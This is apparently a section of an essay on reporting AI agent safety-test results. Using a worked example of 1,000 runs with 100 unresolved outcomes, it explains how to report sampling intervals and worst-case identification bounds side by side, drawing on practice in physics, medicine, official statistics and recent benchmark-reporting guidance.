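In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers can use two numbers without having to learn much that is new. He imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. The evidence supports a star on one of the six sides, a share he calls Belief, and permits stars on up to four, a share he calls Plausibility. The equivalent figures for the agent are the harm rates of 4% and 14%. Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. He does not test whether officials who ask both questions make better decisions, and he warns that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability.

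Wide bounds can also serve people who want to avoid a decision, because whichever side has the burden of proof can't meet it. An opponent of the agent could refuse release until the upper bound, calculated without any assumptions, falls below 5%. Reviewers would then have to resolve more than 90 of the 100 runs, even if every recovered run turned out to be safe. A developer who has already released the agent could use the same bounds as an excuse, pointing out that nobody has shown the harm rate to be above 4%.

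Publishing only 4.4% would not prevent this, since a critic could just as easily publish 14%. The developer and the regulator could do more by agreeing before the test on a limit, a decision rule, and a date by which experts will audit a random sample of unresolved runs. The audit date would limit the delay, and the agreement would keep either side from choosing its assumptions after seeing the results.

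Such an agreement may well use a single number. Manski accepts single numbers in financial accounting, where a transaction needs a fixed amount. He praises the US accounting standards for requiring accountants to label estimates as such and explain their limitations. A release rule is similar, and could require the upper end of the 95% interval after the audit to be below the limit. The estimate of 5.0% is exactly at the limit, but the audit of 50 runs gives an upper end of 6.5%, so the developer would hold back the agent.

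## How should the two intervals be reported together?

Developers and regulators can apply a release rule only if the safety report gives the numbers the rule requires. The table shows the minimum a report should contain, using the test of 1,000 runs and a limit of 5%. In this example, 70 of the unresolved logs ended early and the other 30 fit both verdicts.

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of all runs of this kind that end in harm |
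| Cases | 1,000 independent runs: 860 safe, 40 harmful, 100 unresolved |
| Reasons for unobserved outcomes | 70 logs ended early, 30 records fit both verdicts |
| Point estimate | 4.4%, if unresolved runs are as harmful as resolved ones |
| Bootstrap interval (95%) | 3.1% to 5.8%, from redrawing single resolved runs |
| Identification interval | 4% to 14%, with no assumption about the unresolved runs |
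| Combined interval (95%) | 3.0% to 15.8%, for the true harm rate |
| Breakdown value for the 5% limit | 10% of unresolved runs harmful; after allowing for sampling error, none |

The counts are the most useful line in the table. If the runs are independent, a reader can use the three counts to recalculate every estimate and interval in the table and to try other assumptions. The reader needs the counts for each task if the runs are grouped by task. A reader who sees only 4.4% and 3.1% to 5.8% can use the standard error formula to estimate a sample of about 900 runs, but cannot tell that the test had 1,000.

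The reasons runs are unresolved determine which assumptions are believable. Suppose a server outage had erased 70 logs completely, regardless of what the agent was doing at the time. Those runs would be a random subset of the 1,000, and the evaluator could fairly drop them. That would leave 930 runs, 40 of them harmful and 30 unresolved, and the bounds would narrow from 4–14% to 4.3–7.5%. The evaluator could not drop runs left unresolved because their logs ended early, since those runs are not a random subset.

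A point estimate should be reported with its assumption because the same counts can give several estimates. For example, sorting the runs by tool raised the estimate from 4.4% to 4.8%. Keller and colleagues list implicit assumptions among the problems with common ways of reporting benchmark results. The same applies to the identification interval, since both 4% to 14% and 4.4% to 5.3% are identification intervals for this test. For the bootstrap interval, the report should state what the evaluator redrew. In the earlier variation with 90 tasks, redrawing whole tasks instead of single runs widened the interval to between 1.1% and 8.9%.

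With a combined interval, readers don't have to merge the other two themselves, which many would do by adding the widths in quadrature. The report should state what the combined interval is meant to cover, because an interval for the whole identification range would be slightly wider, at 2.8% to 16.2%.

Readers can use the breakdown value to see what they would have to believe about the unresolved runs to accept the conclusion. Here, a value of "none" means that the agent would not pass even if every unresolved run were safe. If nobody has set a limit, the evaluator can instead report that every 10 harmful runs among the unresolved ones add one percentage point to the harm rate. If the bounds are too hard to calculate, as with METR's time horizons, the evaluator can report the result under each treatment of the doubtful runs and label these results as treatments, not bounds.

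### Two sentences for a summary

Most readers will see only the summary. For the example, it could say:

> Reviewers judged 40 of 1,000 test runs harmful and could not resolve another 100, so between 4% and 14% of the runs ended in harm. Allowing for sampling error widens that range to 3.0% to 15.8% (95% interval). If the unresolved runs were harmful at the same rate as the resolved ones, the estimate is 4.4% (95% bootstrap interval 3.1% to 5.8%). Neither calculation shows that the harm rate is below the 5% limit.

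The range comes before the estimate so that a reader who stops after the first sentence still learns about the 100 runs. The second sentence states the condition before the 4.4%, which makes the number a little harder to quote without the condition.

The summary also does not call 4.4% the "probability" that the agent does harm. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends terms such as "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" for benchmark results, arguing that "probability" encourages readers to apply a result to situations the benchmark did not cover.

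### Drawing the two intervals

A chart for the example needs two bars and a horizontal axis from 0% to 16%. The upper bar runs from 3.1% to 5.8%, with a dot at 4.4% and the label "Sampling error, 900 resolved runs only". The lower bar runs from 4% to 14% and has the label "100 unresolved runs, no assumption about how they ended". It has no dot because no value inside it is better supported by the data than any other. A vertical line marks the 5% limit, and a thin line below the bars can show the combined interval of 3.0% to 15.8%.

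It helps to give the bars different colours or patterns and to label each with what would shorten it: "more runs" for the upper bar and "recovered outcomes" for the lower one.

A single error bar can't show this difference. If the evaluator draws only the combined interval, the chart will look almost the same as the chart for the test of 84 fully resolved runs, which had an interval of 3.2% to 15.8%. Many readers will take the middle of the bar, 9.4%, for the best estimate. The evaluator could put a dot at 4.4%, but the bar would extend 1.4 points to its left and 11.4 to its right. Software that draws only symmetric error bars would extend the bar 11.4 points on both sides, so it would start at −7%.

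Nested error bars don't work well here either. Physicists often use them to show the statistical error between two inner marks and the total error as the full length of the bar. But the bootstrap interval starts at 3.1%, below the lowest value in the identification interval, so neither interval fits inside the other.

A chart comparing several agents needs two bars for each agent. Agent B from the earlier comparison had no unresolved runs, so its second bar shrinks to a tick at 7.0%. The evaluator should still draw the tick and label it "all outcomes known", or readers may think nobody did the calculation.

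### Statistical and systematic errors in physics

Particle physicists have long reported two errors side by side. In 2015, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass as 125.09 ± 0.21 (statistical) ± 0.11 (systematic) gigaelectronvolts. The statistical error reflects the limited number of collisions, and the systematic error comes mostly from uncertainty about how accurately the detectors measure energy and momentum. Because the two errors are reported separately, readers can see that the limited number of collisions contributed more uncertainty than the systematic effects did.

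The format would suit safety reports, but a systematic error is usually a different kind of quantity from an identification interval. The 0.11 is a standard deviation, not a limit, so the systematic effect could be larger. Physicists estimate the systematic error partly by measuring particles whose masses they already know, and more collisions can improve that calibration. They combine the two errors in quadrature, which gives 0.24 here. By contrast, more runs don't narrow the bounds of 4% and 14%, and those bounds can't validly be combined with sampling error in quadrature.

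Measurement scientists have a standard way to turn limits into a standard deviation. The international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (2008) says that someone who knows only the limits of a quantity can treat every value between them as equally probable, which makes the standard deviation half the distance between the limits divided by √3. For the agent, this gives 5/√3, or 2.9 points. Combining it in quadrature with the midpoint's standard error of 0.75 points gives a 95% interval of 3.2% to 14.8%. If every unresolved run was harmful, this interval would contain the true rate in only about 77% of tests. The conversion is reasonable for many small, unrelated errors in a laboratory, but risky when one unknown dominates the result.

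Some physicists avoid the conversion. The CKMfitter group, which combines measurements of how quarks change type, uses something much closer to an identification interval. It lets certain theoretical errors take any value between fixed limits without preferring any.

### Ratings in medicine

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often use GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and can be lowered to "moderate", "low" or "very low" for five reasons. One is *imprecision*, which mostly means that the confidence interval is too wide to support a decision. Another is *risk of bias*, which can arise when researchers never learn some patients' outcomes. The other three are inconsistent results, indirect evidence and publication bias.

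The first two reasons correspond roughly to the two intervals. In the test of 1,000 runs, a GRADE-style assessment could lower the rating for imprecision because the bootstrap interval includes the 5% limit, and for risk of bias because the unresolved runs could change the conclusion. With 100,000 runs and the same shares, only risk of bias would remain as a reason to lower the rating.

GRADE's advice on missing outcomes also resembles a breakdown calculation. Guyatt and colleagues (2017), in *GRADE guidelines 17*, advise reviewers to recalculate a result under increasingly extreme assumptions about the patients with missing data. If the conclusion holds under extreme but plausible assumptions, reviewers have no reason to lower the rating for missing data.

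A certainty rating, however, is a word rather than a range. A reader who sees "low" certainty knows to be careful, but not whether the harm rate might be 6% or 14%. Risk of bias also covers problems unrelated to missing outcomes, such as patients who knew which treatment they were getting. A safety report could use a similar rating for problems that nobody can quantify, such as a pool of tasks that omits important situations. But the evaluator can calculate a range for unresolved runs and has little reason to replace it with a word.

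### Official statistics

Government statisticians distinguish *sampling error* from *nonsampling error*, which covers all other sources of error, including missing answers, false answers and processing mistakes. They usually quantify only sampling error, and often leave even that out of announcements. Significance's *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* criticizes news releases for presenting official estimates "with little if any mention of potential error".

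In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Manski describes how this works in the Current Population Survey, the US household survey that provides official figures on employment and income. When a household doesn't answer a question, the Census Bureau usually copies the answer of a similar household. If the whole interview is missing, the bureau uses similar interviews instead. It says that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

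That statement is honest, but readers can't calculate anything from it. Manski instead calculated worst-case bounds for median household income and for the share of families with low incomes. He recommends the Imbens and Manski interval to cover both sampling and nonresponse error. A statistical agency could keep its usual imputed estimate and print such an interval beside it.

Neither of the usual ways of classifying errors in official statistics quite matches the distinction between sampling and identification uncertainty. *Measuring and Communicating the Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (Mazzi, Mitchell and Carausu, 2021) reviews the traditional division into sampling and nonsampling error and a newer one that Manski proposed in 2015. Manski distinguishes *transitory* uncertainty, which disappears when late data arrive; *permanent* uncertainty, which doesn't; and *conceptual*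 uncertainty about what a statistic means. Sampling error and missing answers are both permanent, so an agency that adopted his categories would still have to report them separately. The traditional division separates them, but it groups missing answers with errors that have no known limits. Mazzi and his co-authors acknowledge that some of these errors are hard to measure, particularly in administrative records and very large datasets.

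### What AI guidance asks for

AI safety benchmarks also tend to mention uncertainty without calculating it. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty in some form, typically in a disclaimer, but most gave single numbers without confidence intervals. For 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a proportion, such as the share of harmful responses. Worst-case bounds on a proportion take a few seconds to calculate, so most of these benchmarks could report an identification interval if they published the number of cases without a score.

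In one of their examples, the benchmark AIR 2024 scores each response as harmful compliance, an ambiguous response or a refusal, and reports the share of refusals as its main result. A refusal rate of 89% means that the model complied in at most 11% of cases, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell how many of the 11% were ambiguous. The benchmark recorded the ambiguous responses, so they would only need to be reported on a separate line.

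In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing, and took comments on it until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST's announcement of the draft, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalize beyond what a benchmark covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft separates the same two sources of sampling uncertainty as Miller's formula, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of questions. The draft also warns that the analysis may not account for factors that can bias the results, such as prompt format or the conditions in which the model performs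 a task. Unresolved outcomes could be included among these factors.

The guide is voluntary, so it doesn't require evaluators to account for unobserved outcomes, but two of its suggestions would help readers do so. One is that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. The other is releasing transcripts, which the guide describes as an emerging practice. With both, an outsider could count the unresolved runs and try to classify them, if the evaluator had marked those runs as unresolved instead of deleting them.

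The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, followed in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which still linked to the NIST draft. The guide calls for "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals. It also instructs evaluators to search transcripts for cheating, refusals and formatting errors, categorize these failures and record what they did about them.

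That record would supply the reasons for many missing outcomes, but the guide has no instructions for counting such runs in the final rate or for reporting a range. It suggests that evaluators consider repeating the affected parts of a test. Evaluators who do so should still count the first attempts, because leaving them out would in effect drop the unresolved runs. The guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, of AI agents and of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which it leaves to other documents. Those tests make up a large part of safety testing.

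NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, requires authors to complete a checklist. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, reproduce it at the end of their paper. The seventh item asks whether the authors report error bars or other information about statistical significance. The accompanying guidelines want them to state:

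- which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the random split of the data or the random start of training
- how they calculated the error bars, for example with a formula or a bootstrap
- what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors
- whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

They also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. An evaluator who follows these instructions for the agent will name the bootstrap, say that it redraws single runs and perhaps mention that the runs are independent. The item would not prompt the evaluator to mention the 100 missing outcomes. Under another item, on limitations, authors are asked to point out strong assumptions and how robust the results are if those assumptions fail. They could include the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, but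 only if they recognise that they have made it.

For some papers, this matters little. Kim et al.'s method for steering language models away from their usual mistakes relies on a program, such as a compiler, that accepts or rejects each output. Because every output gets a verdict, there are no missing outcomes for their 95% bootstrap intervals, based on 10,000 redraws, to leave out. The item fits that kind of experiment much better than a safety test with human reviewers and incomplete logs.

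An extra question on the checklist could close the gap: "How many cases have no recorded outcome, why, and what would the result be if all of them had failed or all had succeeded?" Some people would object to the addition. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) describes how the checklist's request for error bars grew between 2023 and 2024 into detailed instructions about sources of variation and methods of calculation, and calls this "statistics creep". The complaint has some merit, because authors can answer a checklist with standard phrases, much as most safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty with a disclaimer. To answer the extra question, authors would at least have to give a count and two percentages, which are harder to replace with a standard phrase.

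### Whether readers lose trust

An evaluator may worry that two intervals will confuse readers, or that a range as wide as 4% to 14% will make the report look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested part of this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read a statement containing a number, on topics such as immigration or global warming. Some saw the number alone, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, and another repeated an earlier result with a national sample under a plan registered in advance.

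People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from the verbal statements, while numerical ranges had little effect. Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later tested more than 10,000 people, mainly with statistics about COVID-19. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague verbal statement lowered both. On this evidence, "4% to 14%" should lower trust less than "some outcomes could not be determined, so the true rate may be higher".

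All of this concerns ranges around a central number, which the identification interval doesn't have. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider et al., 2021) comes closer to the problem of missing outcomes, because it tested how readers respond to a GRADE-style rating that the evidence itself is weak. Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. They told some that the quality of the evidence was low, some that it was high, and some nothing about its quality. Those told it was low trusted the information about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those told nothing, while those told it was high responded much like those told nothing.

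So telling readers that evidence is weak can reduce their trust, though the effect was small. But people who were told nothing about quality treated weak evidence as if it were strong, which is a reason to tell them. Readers who see only 4.4% with an interval of 3.1% to 5.8% could easily do the same. If they trust the figure less after learning about the 100 unresolved runs, that is appropriate, because the figure depends on an untested assumption.

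It is harder to tell whether reporting both intervals would confuse readers, because these experiments mostly measured trust and showed ordinary people one piece of uncertainty at a time. They did not test officials on two intervals with different causes, or check whether readers could tell which one would narrow with more data. An evaluator can easily check by showing a draft summary to a few of its intended readers and asking them whether another 9,000 runs would narrow the range of 4% to 14%, and whether 9% is the most likely harm rate. If many of them answer yes to either question, the summary needs rewriting before anyone relies on it.
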